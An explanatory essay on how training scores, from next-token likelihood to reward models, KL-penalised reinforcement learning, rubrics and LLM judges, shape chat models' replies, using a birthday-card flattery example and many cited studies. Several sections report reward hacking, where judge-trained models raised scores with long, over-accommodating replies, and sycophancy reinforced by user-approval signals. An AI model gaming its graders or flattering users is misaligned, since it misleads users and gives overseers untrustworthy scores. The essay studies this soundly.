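# Explaining a chat model's replies by the scores it was trained on

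## What scores is a chat model trained on?

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to reply to users' messages in the role of an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. During training, developers compute a number for a piece of text, such as how probable the model makes it or how highly a grader rates it, and adjust the model's parameters (the billions of values that determine its output) to raise or lower that number. A number used this way is a training score. People who want to know why a chat model flatters, hedges or repeats itself often point to its training scores. This is reasonable because the scores did shape the model, but it is harder to say which score caused the behavior and how.

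For example, a user writing a birthday card for her sister might paste in one line and ask whether the apostrophe in "don't" is in the right place. The model says the line is warm and witty and her sister is sure to love it, confirms that the apostrophe is right, and asks whether she would like more ideas for the card. Only the confirmation answers her question. She did not ask for a compliment or more ideas.

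A chat model may use pleasantries because the text it learned from is full of them. People who compared replies during training, or a grading program, may also have picked the warmer ones. Or the model may be writing the part of a friendly assistant, and friendly assistants talk like that. The text, the human choices and the grading programs each affect training through a different score, at a different stage, so saying that the model "was trained to" use pleasantries explains little unless we also say which score was involved.

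### The likelihood of text

Given a run of tokens, which are words or parts of words, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), a guide for lay readers, describes this task as automated prediction of the next word, which researchers have worked on for decades. To produce text, a program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

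The first stage of training uses the same predictions. The developer feeds in existing text, checks how much probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. The score for a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if the text is "What a line", and the model gives 0.5 to "What", 0.2 to "a" after "What", and 0.1 to "line" after "What a", the score is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01.

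For a page of prose, the product would have hundreds of zeros after the decimal point, so people use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithms of the three tokens' probabilities are about −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, which add up to about −4.6. This sum is the log-likelihood of the text. It is never above zero, and it is closer to zero when the model gives the text a higher probability.

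Developers usually run this procedure on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). The result is a base model, which only continues text. Lambert gave the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. It named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, wrote two sentences, with the dates of Bush's terms, and stopped.

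Post-training is everything that turns a base model into an assistant. Much of what follows concerns post-training, but the base model also appears in the formula for what reinforcement learning does.

### A conversation as one document

A base model does not treat a prompt as a message addressed to it. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with one about the capital of Germany, since lists of quiz questions are a common kind of document. This example is from the RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which also explains how developers work around the problem.

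A program uses a template to join all the messages so far into one sequence of tokens, with special markers that show where each message begins and ends and who is supposed to have written it. There are traditionally three roles: the system, which gives instructions from whoever runs the service, the user, and the assistant. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, token by token, until it produces the marker that closes the turn. The program then shows the new text to the user. When the user replies, the program adds the reply to the end and passes the whole sequence to the model again.

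The model processes a conversation as one growing document in which it writes the Assistant's lines. Its input includes its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages. Next-token prediction doesn't by itself make the model stop after the Assistant's line, and it could go on to write the user's next message too, so it has to learn to end its turn. The RLHF Book describes a small exercise in which a base model with one billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred steps of training on example replies, it gives short answers that end properly.

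### Example replies

That training on examples, usually called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning, is the first step of post-training. The developer collects prompts with good replies and raises the log-likelihood of those replies. The score is the same sum as before, except that it counts only the assistant's tokens. The model reads the user's messages, but the training does not reward it for predicting them. For a conversation of several turns, the RLHF Book gives two common options: counting only the last reply or counting every reply the assistant made.

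Imitation of this kind could account for the birthday-card reply without anybody having preferred it to anything. If many of the examples open with a kind word and close with an offer of help, a model that has learned to make such examples probable will do likewise. The RLHF Book happens to illustrate the template of the Tülu models with a reply that ends "How can I assist you today?" (It's there to show the format, so it says nothing about how common such endings are in the data.)

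InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for the field, used roughly 10,000 such examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million, most of them generated by other models, including GPT-4o. A new model can therefore get a turn of phrase from an older model whose own training scores produced it, so the new model's rewards alone may not explain the habit.

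### From people's choices to one number

Example replies show the model what to write but not which of two decent replies is better, so developers also ask people to read a prompt and two replies and pick one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which is a second language model altered to output a single number for a reply instead of a next token.

The link between the number and the choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparison, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of replies A and B to the same prompt. Then

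P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. The developer again fits the model by maximum likelihood, this time adjusting the reward model's parameters to make people's actual choices between texts as probable as possible.

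Only differences between rewards matter in this formula, so adding 100 to every reward leaves every probability the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing the policy that training aims for. A reward of 4.5 for the birthday-card reply therefore explains nothing unless we also know what the same reward model gives that reply without the compliment.

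The score is for the reply as a whole, so the compliment, the answer and the closing question share it. If people chose the reply because the answer was right, the compliment gets credit too, at least until other comparisons in the data separate the two.

The choices are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two early OpenAI projects in which two annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time, respectively. The paper also notes that annotators came largely from the United States and Southeast Asia and may not share everyone's preferences. A reward model summarises the judgements of particular people following particular instructions.

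### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Once the developer has a reward, it can train the model on the model's own replies. In this stage the model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical recipe. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 replies. Each reply gets a reward, and the program subtracts the average reward of the 16. Training then makes replies with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

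If we apply that procedure to the birthday card, all 16 replies probably get the apostrophe right, because it is easy. If so, the differences in reward must come from something else, such as tone, length or how the reply ends. In the standard setup that the RLHF Book describes, an episode is one prompt and one reply, and the reply doesn't affect the next prompt, so the closing question would get its reward before anyone had answered it.

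Left to itself this process goes wrong. Korbak and colleagues show that if expected reward is the only aim, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. They stress that this would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because the fault is in the aim: it gives no credit for variety. So developers add a charge for moving away from the model they started with, usually the one that came out of training on example replies. The policy's aim becomes

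average reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. To compute it, take replies that the policy writes, subtract each reply's log-likelihood under the starting model from its log-likelihood under the policy, and average the results. It is zero when the two models agree. The positive number β sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason for the charge besides variety, which is that a reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it learned from, and a policy that wanders far away will be collecting scores that mean little.

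This aim has an exact best solution, and it is the most useful formula in the subject:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, or the whole conversation so far, and y is one complete reply. The left-hand side is the probability that the best policy gives to y after x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The reward is r(x,y), β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and exp is the exponential function. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

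*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves that the policy in the formula is the best one by rewriting the objective for any policy q as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of q from that policy. The first term does not depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the objective is highest when q is the policy in the formula.

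As a made-up example, suppose only two replies to the card question are possible. The starting model writes the plain one 80% of the time and the one with the compliment 20% of the time. The plain reply has reward 0, the complimentary one has reward 1, and β is 1. The plain reply keeps its weight of 0.8, and the complimentary one gets 0.2 × e, or about 0.54. Z is the sum, about 1.34, so the complimentary reply's new share is 0.54 / 1.34, or about 40%, double its share before training. A smaller β would increase the effect of the same one-point difference, so a slight preference among graders can become a habit in the model.

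Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference. The starting model is the prior belief about what a reply looks like, the reward is the evidence, and training updates the prior using that evidence. This seems to me more than a change of vocabulary.

Explaining a reply by its reward is always incomplete without the starting model, because the reward only re-weights replies that the starting model might have written anyway. A reply that the starting model makes extremely unlikely needs a very large reward to appear.

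In practice nobody computes the best policy, since nobody can list every possible reply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the usual algorithms as approximations that sample some replies, score them and update the model step by step. It also describes how, as β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward replies among those the starting model could produce. Real training runs only approximate the policy given by the formula, and how closely they do so varies.

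Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to train the policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Many open models have been trained with their method, direct preference optimization. For such a model, there may be no reward model to score the birthday card, only the comparisons it was trained on.

### Rewards in use in 2025 and 2026

The formula works with any r, and developers have used several kinds. According to Baldo and colleagues, earlier training relied mostly on reward models fitted to human choices, and checkable answers are now the standard. For a mathematical problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it runs tests. Such a check neither encourages nor discourages compliments, so the model can keep whatever manner it already had as long as its answers are correct. But a developer may add other terms to r. *A Cheap Verifier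 is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and answer length among the things one might want to reward besides correctness.

Most conversation has no answer key, so written rubrics have come into use for scoring replies. A rubric splits the quality of a reply into separate criteria, an LLM judge (a language model instructed to grade) assesses the reply on each one, and a program combines the verdicts into one reward. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) traces how rubrics, first used to evaluate finished models, became a source of rewards for training them.

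*Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model from the Qwen family on 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria from experts. Running the judge for 50 training steps cost about $12. The average rubric score in training rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, and then fell. Results from a second judge pointed in the same direction but were inconclusive, because both the judge and the replies had changed.

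Baldo and colleagues observe that a rubric rewards what its writers thought to include. For the birthday card, flattery doesn't lower the score if no criterion mentions it, and may raise the score if a criterion asks for a "supportive tone".

Judges can also score replies using general instructions instead of a rubric for each prompt. The RLHF Book reprints a well-known set, which tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore length. The list doesn't include warmth, but a judge may still give warm replies higher scores, and would then be passing on a preference from its own training.

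Scores can also be based on written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares replies using a list of principles, and its choices replace people's. Lambert says that much of the feedback in RLHF now comes from AI, although the name refers to human feedback.

Large developers mix these. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which itself combines rubric scores, an overall score and checks by code, cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that such signals matter in large-scale training. The plainest description from a leading company is in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After training a model on example replies, OpenAI rates the model's own replies on whether they are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave.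 The weight given to each of these signals matters as much as the choice of signals. For an update in April 2025, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it later wrote can favour agreeable replies.

So "the reward" for a commercial chat model is usually a weighted total, and outsiders seldom know its parts. The RLHF Book notes that the makers of the most complex models have not published their full recipes. For most products, then, the claim that some reward produced the compliment is a hypothesis about a number its proponents haven't seen.

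### Three meanings of "the model's own criteria"

People also word this explanation differently, saying that the model flattered the card-writer because flattery is good "by the model's own criteria". That phrase can refer to three different things.

"Score" may mean the training score, which is the number that the reward model, the judge or the log-likelihood calculation assigned to replies of this sort during training. The finished product normally doesn't include the reward model, and no one grades the birthday-card reply as it appears on the screen.

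The score may be one computed from the trained model's probabilities. The simplest is the log-likelihood of the reply. Another is the difference between that log-likelihood and the one under the starting model, which shows what training made more probable. Up to a constant for each prompt, β times this difference is the implicit reward, the reward for which the trained model would be the best policy. Such a reward exists for every trained model, however its training went, as long as the starting model could have written the same replies. The implicit reward is therefore useful for measurement, but finding one reveals little about how the model was trained. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* notes that the implicit reward changes as the parameters change, and that the identity that defines it does not imply that training maximised any fixed reward.

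The score in such an explanation may also be one that the model itself represents or pursues. The model's computation would then include an estimate of how well a reply will rate, and that estimate would guide its choice of words. Neither the training score nor the probabilities can establish that this happens. A model that has learned to open with a compliment after messages of a certain kind can earn just as much reward as one that estimates the grade.

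The three can differ, and the formula shows how this happens for training scores and probabilities. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a reply's log-likelihood under the best policy as its log-likelihood under the starting model, plus its reward divided by β, minus a constant that depends on the prompt. So a reply can be probable because it scored well, or because it was already common under the starting model and scored no worse than the rest.

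In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed sharply between reward models, even those from the same developer. One small reward model put "LOVE" and "felicity" near the top. Fine-tuned chat models instead gave the highest probabilities to common words such as "The" and "A".

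The comparison is loose because a reward model scores "The" as a complete answer, while for a chat model it may be the start of a sensible sentence. Christian and colleagues also allow that another wording of the prompt might have brought the two closer. Still, anyone who read the chat models' probabilities as a record of what graders like would have concluded that graders' favorite answer for the greatest thing ever was "The".

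## What does likelihood explain about a model's replies?

"The" presumably ranked so high because many English sentences begin with it. Training by likelihood makes a model favor common text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked whether this preference also distorts a model's answers to exact questions. Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it, and the embers are the traces it leaves when people use the model for something else.

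They call their approach teleological, after the Greek word for a goal. They start from the task a system developed to perform, work out what would help with it, and predict from this where the system will do well or badly. Biologists reason this way about animals. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, does better on spatial memory tests than the scrub jay, which relies much less on buried food.

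Language models are trained to predict the next token of internet text. From this, McCoy and colleagues derive three factors that should affect a model's accuracy on any other task: how often the task appears in such text, how probable the correct output is as text, and how probable the input is. They expected the input's probability to matter least. All three should have some effect even when a fixed rule gives one right answer and a person who knew the rule would do equally well on every example.

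### Ciphers and likely sentences

In the cipher rot-13, which people in puzzle forums use to hide hints, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet. To decode a message, a model has to find the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate message fits the cipher text, and the second is how common that message is as English. With perfect knowledge of the rule, the first factor is zero for every message except the correct one, so the second makes no difference. But a network's estimates are rarely perfect, and if several candidates seem to fit, the most common one gains an advantage. A rare task makes this worse because the model has seen few examples of it and estimates the fit poorly. A rare input matters mainly when the model can get the answer only from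 training data containing that input, as with a public figure's birthday.

The version published a year later, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), covers five models and 11 tasks. It used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how probable each test sentence was. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" is a likely sentence, and "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" is an unlikely one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the unlikely ones.

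A scrambled sentence differs from ordinary text in more than one way, so a test that changed a single word is more convincing. The correct answer to one item was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". On items like this, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more common sentence more often than the correct one.

Task frequency also had a large effect. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large collection of web text, and under 3% on every other shift. Someone counting letters would find a shift of 12 no harder than a shift of 13. The likelihood of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it got 21% of the likely ones right and 11% of the unlikely ones.

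These figures are now out of date. They come from models that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, and McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others. GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, whose effects they left for future work. They conjecture that next-token prediction shapes a model more than instruction tuning does, because it makes up far more of the training.

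### What remains in reasoning models

In 2024 the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought (intermediate working) before it answers. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, a theoretical paper from 2025, gives a reason to expect improvement. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several common algorithms of this kind maximise some increasing function of

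p(C | x) = the sum of π(y | x) over all correct answers y,

where x is the question and C is the set of correct answers. A correct answer counts in full here however unusual it is as text, so "changed" would earn nothing and "chanted" everything.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports a large improvement for o1 but the same pattern. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. On all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1 also tended to use more tokens in its hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable.

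The effect of task frequency had become harder to detect with o1. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but it used far more tokens for the second letters. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tests were too easy, so they made some harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also did better with rot-13 than with rot-12 when the hidden sentences were less probable.

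Later studies contain similar signs, though each is indirect. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to shift the nonsense string "udnler coptzh" back by three letters. It got the second word right but turned the first into "ranker" instead of "rakibo". This is a single case, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. *Rashid* (2026) reports that a model consistently mistook enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French for English, although it often identified Polish correctly.

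In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small chat models strings of random letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. The letters gave no evidence for one shift over another, yet all three models clearly favored some shifts. Google's Gemma 3 4B concentrated on one shift, possibly because Caesar's traditional cipher uses a shift of three. All three models had been through instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show which stage of training created the preference.

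Errors on exact tasks can have other causes. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on problems with a single correct answer, such as long additions, and found that accuracy fell steeply once the output passed a certain length. *Counting as a minimal probe of language model reliability*, which covers more than a hundred model variants, attributes counting failures to models running out of a limited supply of internal states that work like fingers, and then guessing.

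That competes with the explanation in *Embers*, where models counted lists most accurately when the total was a common number such as 30. Both explanations may be right if a model that has lost count guesses a common number, but that needs testing. None of these later studies varied the probability of the correct answer while keeping the task fixed, so the size of the effect in a 2026 model is unknown. A model that can run code can also avoid the problem by decoding the message with a short program.

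### Why early chatbots answered "I don't know"

The neural chatbots of the mid-2010s had no post-training, so their replies show the effect of likelihood alone. Researchers trained a network on pairs of messages and replies, then had it produce the most likely reply to a new message. Li, Galley and colleagues did this with 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015). When they entered "How old are you?", the top reply was "I don't know.", with an average log-likelihood of −0.79. "Twenty-five." ranked much lower at −1.64, close to "Five." (−1.66) and "Eight." (−1.71).

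"I don't know" appears in 0.45% of the sentences in their data, which is a lot for one phrase, and it suits almost any question. When the question is about someone's age, the probability of an informative answer is split among many ages, so each one can be less likely than "I don't know" even if people usually do give their age.

Li and colleagues concluded that likelihood was the wrong objective for conversation. They proposed maximum mutual information, which measures how much a message and a reply tell us about each other. Writing S for the message and T for the reply, one picks the T that maximises

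log p(T|S) − λ log p(T).

The second term penalizes replies that are common in general. With λ = 0 the score is ordinary likelihood, and with λ = 1 it is the mutual information of the pair, log [p(S,T) / (p(S)p(T))].

As an invented example, suppose "I don't know" has probability 0.02 after the question about age and 0.0045 across all conversations, while "Twenty-five" has 0.005 and 0.0001. Ranked by likelihood, "I don't know" comes first. With λ = 1, "I don't know" scores log(0.02/0.0045), about 1.5, and "Twenty-five" scores log(0.005/0.0001), about 3.9, so the specific answer comes first instead.

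Bayes' rule turns the same criterion into

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T),

after dropping a term that is the same for every reply. The new term, log p(S|T), is high when one could guess the message from the reply. "Twenty-five" gives a fair clue to the question, and "I don't know" gives hardly any.

Subtracting log p(T) penalises fluent English along with clichés, so some replies were ungrammatical, and Li and colleagues limited the penalty to the first few words. The form that uses p(S|T) can only score a finished reply, so they generated a long list of candidates by likelihood and then re-ranked it. On Twitter conversations, re-ranking raised the number of different word pairs per word generated from 0.107 to 0.270. It also raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with people's actual replies, from 4.31 to 5.22.

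However, they still trained the networks by likelihood and used mutual information only to choose among replies. The improvement therefore shows that models trained by likelihood could give livelier replies with a better method of choosing among them. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) instead builds mutual information into the training itself, arguing that maximum-likelihood training makes a model "average out" the replies in its data.

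### The likeliest text is not typical text

A biased coin shows why choosing the most likely reply can go wrong even with a perfect model. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time and we flip it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, with probability 0.9^90 × 0.1^10.

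But about 17 trillion different sequences have exactly ten tails, and together they have a probability of about 13%. Sequences with between 5 and 15 tails account for about 94%. Someone who flipped the coin would almost certainly see some tails, so the most likely single sequence is extremely unrepresentative of what the coin does.

Language has far more possible sequences than the coin. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the number of 100-token texts at about 10^470, for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. No program can compare them all, so the usual shortcut, called greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step. With the coin, greedy decoding gives heads every time, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right.

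Something similar happens with text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that likelihood works well for training, but that searching for the likeliest continuation produces text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. A phrase already in the text can also make its own repetition more probable, which doesn't happen with coin flips. The paper's remedy, nucleus sampling, draws each token at random from the group that holds most of the probability and excludes the many improbable ones.

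*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes that methods like greedy decoding succeed at translation but produce repetitive text when the task is open-ended. This fits the coin example. A source sentence allows relatively few translations, so choosing the most likely one loses little variety, whereas a request for a story allows a wide range of replies.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that likelihood training itself is at fault, rather than the method of choosing words. It reports that models trained this way give repeats and frequent words more probability than they have in human writing. Welleck and colleagues added a training term that lowers the probability of unwanted repetition. The resulting models wrote less repetitive text, even under greedy decoding, and predicted text about as well as before. The coin example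 shows that greedy decoding can produce dull text even from correct probabilities, which is compatible with Welleck and colleagues' finding that the probabilities were also wrong.

If a chat model loops or keeps using the same bland phrase, we need to know how the program picked the tokens before blaming the training. Random sampling makes greedy decoding a less likely explanation. But reward training can concentrate nearly all the probability on a few replies, and sampling will then keep returning them, much as greedy decoding would.

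### The same dialogues, trained with two scores

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, compared likelihood with an LLM judge by training the same model on the same conversations with each. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, an open chat model with three billion parameters, on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations that people wrote, usually seven or eight turns long. They cut each conversation at every turn, which gave 76,052 training examples. In each, the model had to supply the next line, which they could compare with the real one.

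For the judge version, the model wrote 16 candidate lines per example. The judge, another copy of the same Qwen model, compared each candidate with the real line and awarded up to one point for having the same meaning and up to one for including all the information. Gandhi and colleagues had also considered scoring style and intention, but even Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, agreed only modestly with people on those. The KL penalty was weak.

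For the likelihood version, they used supervised fine-tuning on the real lines. They also ran both versions with a chain of thought before the reply. With the judge this is straightforward, since it can score the reply as before. With likelihood, the probability of the real line now depends on which thought the model happened to write. Writing x for the conversation, y for the real line and z for a thought, they maximised

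the average of log p(y|x,z) over thoughts z sampled from the model.

This average is at most log p(y|x), the quantity of interest, so increasing it raises a lower bound on that quantity. In practice, the model writes 16 thoughts, and training favors those that make the real line more probable than the others do, without anyone grading the thoughts for quality. Training also makes the real line more probable after each thought.

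Two annotators then compared 100 of each model's lines with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and picked the more natural and appropriate line. A win rate of 50% means they picked the model's lines as often as the real ones.

| Training | Mean log-probability of the real line | Win rate against the real line |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −3.56 | 36.50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
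| Likelihood with a chain of thought | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| LLM judge | −4.4 | 0% |
| LLM judge with a chain of thought | −10.2 | 0% |

If the log-probabilities are averages per token, as is usual, a typical token of the real line had a probability of about 3% at the start, 18% after fine-tuning and 29% after likelihood training with a chain of thought. Judge training lowered it to about 1% without a chain of thought and a small fraction of 1% with one, but the judge's scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2 and 1.8 respectively. This is reward hacking, in which the reward goes up while the quality it should measure does not.

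The replies that received those scores were long and over-accommodating. They confirmed details that nobody had questioned, asked unnecessary clarifying questions, repeated earlier turns word for word, or put several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these patterns but led to others. The affirmations and extra questions are familiar from chat assistants, and in this experiment we know which score reinforced them.

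The log-probabilities overstate how one-sided the comparison is, because two of the models were trained on that measure. The win rates are a fairer test, but 100 lines and two annotators give only rough estimates. The difference between 47.25% and 49.75% is well within chance, so the study gives little reason to think that the chain of thought made the lines more convincing to people. Even the rise from 36.5% to 47.25% could be partly luck, but luck can't explain why both judge-trained models lost every comparison.

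The judge was also small, and the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers didn't use for training because of its cost. A better judge might therefore have done less damage. The two kinds of training differed in learning rate as well as score, with fine-tuning using a rate ten times higher. The goal was also to sound like a person in a short everyday dialogue, which is different from being a useful assistant. A model that imitated DailyDialog perfectly would answer a question about a rash by offering to stay home from work, which wouldn't help the user.

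### Once post-training has changed the probabilities

The formula for the best policy shows where the starting model's probabilities still matter after reward training. If two replies to the same prompt have equal rewards, the rewards cancel when we divide one probability by the other:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x).

This is why a reward that checks only the apostrophe in the birthday card doesn't change the odds of a compliment. If two replies get different rewards, r₁ and r₂, the odds of the first against the second change by a factor of exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). Without a KL penalty, this formula doesn't apply. The objective p(C|x) depends only on the total probability of correct answers, so it doesn't determine how the model divides that total among different wordings.

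Likelihood therefore gives the clearest predictions where the rewards don't favor one reply over another or the model is unsure. We should expect an assistant to replace unfamiliar wording with familiar wording, for example by giving a well-known quotation in place of a slightly altered one, just as GPT-4 wrote "changed" for "chanted". We should also expect stock phrases to survive when no reward discourages them. As models improve, they are less often unsure about tasks that require an exact answer, so such substitutions should become rarer.

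The style of a reply is harder to explain by likelihood. McCoy and colleagues' conjecture that the longest stage of training matters most is reasonable for decoding ciphers, but it doesn't hold for style. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, about a thousand steps of judge training were enough to turn short conversational lines into rambling, over-polite ones.

It is also circular to say that a chat model gave a compliment because compliments are likely, since every reply sampled from the model was probable enough to come up. Calling the model "just a next-token predictor" doesn't explain the compliment either, because that is equally true when it doesn't give one. Likelihood explains the compliment only if the base model, given the same conversation, already writes it often. If the compliment becomes common only after training on example replies, likelihood is still the score responsible,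 but the explanation is what those examples contained. If it becomes common only during reinforcement learning, the rewards are the place to look for an explanation.

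## How do reward scores shape the style of replies?

We can also use the formula for the best policy to calculate how far training amplifies a slight preference among graders. Suppose a starting model puts a bulleted list in 20% of its replies to some kind of question, and a reply with a list earns 0.5 more reward than one without. Graders would then choose the reply with the list about 62% of the time, by the Bradley–Terry formula.

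Before training, the odds of a list are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Under the best policy, they are exp(0.5/β) times higher, so the result depends heavily on β, the strength of the KL penalty:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Replies with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 12.2 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

The graders' preference is the same in every row. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. So two reward models that rank all replies identically can produce different policies, and we can't infer much from β unless we also know how widely the rewards are spread.

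The table is based on the assumption that, apart from the extra 0.5, rewards are distributed the same way among replies with and without lists. This assumption matters more as β gets smaller, because with a weak penalty a group's highest rewards matter more than its average. If instead every reply with a list earned 1.5, while half of the others earned 0 and half earned 2, lists would still earn 0.5 more on average. But at β = 0.1 they would fall to about 0.3% of replies, because the highest-scoring replies would all be in prose.

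### The general rule

We can do the same for any feature of a reply and any pattern of rewards. Let f(y) be 1 if reply y has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and write s for 1/β, so that s grows as the KL penalty weakens. Under the best policy, the share of replies with the feature is

F(s) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(s·r(x,y)) · f(y) / Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(s·r(x,y)),

where both sums run over all possible replies. Differentiating either sum with respect to s multiplies each of its terms by r(x,y). The quotient rule then gives

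dF/ds = E[f·r] − E[f]·E[r] = Cov(f, r),

where E is the average over replies from the best policy at that value of s. The covariance is positive when replies with the feature earn more reward on average than replies without it.

For a feature that a reply either has or lacks, the covariance is F(1 − F) times the difference in average reward between the two groups. In the list example it starts at 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, so the share of replies with lists initially rises at a rate of 8 percentage points per unit of 1/β. The share rises fastest when half the replies contain a list. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that the total change from the starting model equals the covariance of f with exp(r/β) under the starting model, divided by Z(x).

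If f is the reward, the covariance becomes the variance of the reward, which is never negative. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives this as a step in a proof about policies of the same form. So as the KL penalty weakens, the best policy's average reward rises or stays level, even if its replies get worse.

We can't tell from the covariance whether lists themselves affect the reward model's score. If thorough answers score higher and tend to contain lists, lists will become more common even if formatting has no effect on the score. To find out which features affect the score, researchers change one feature of a reply and try to keep the rest the same.

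### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, technical jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other because rewriting can also change an answer in ways unrelated to the feature.

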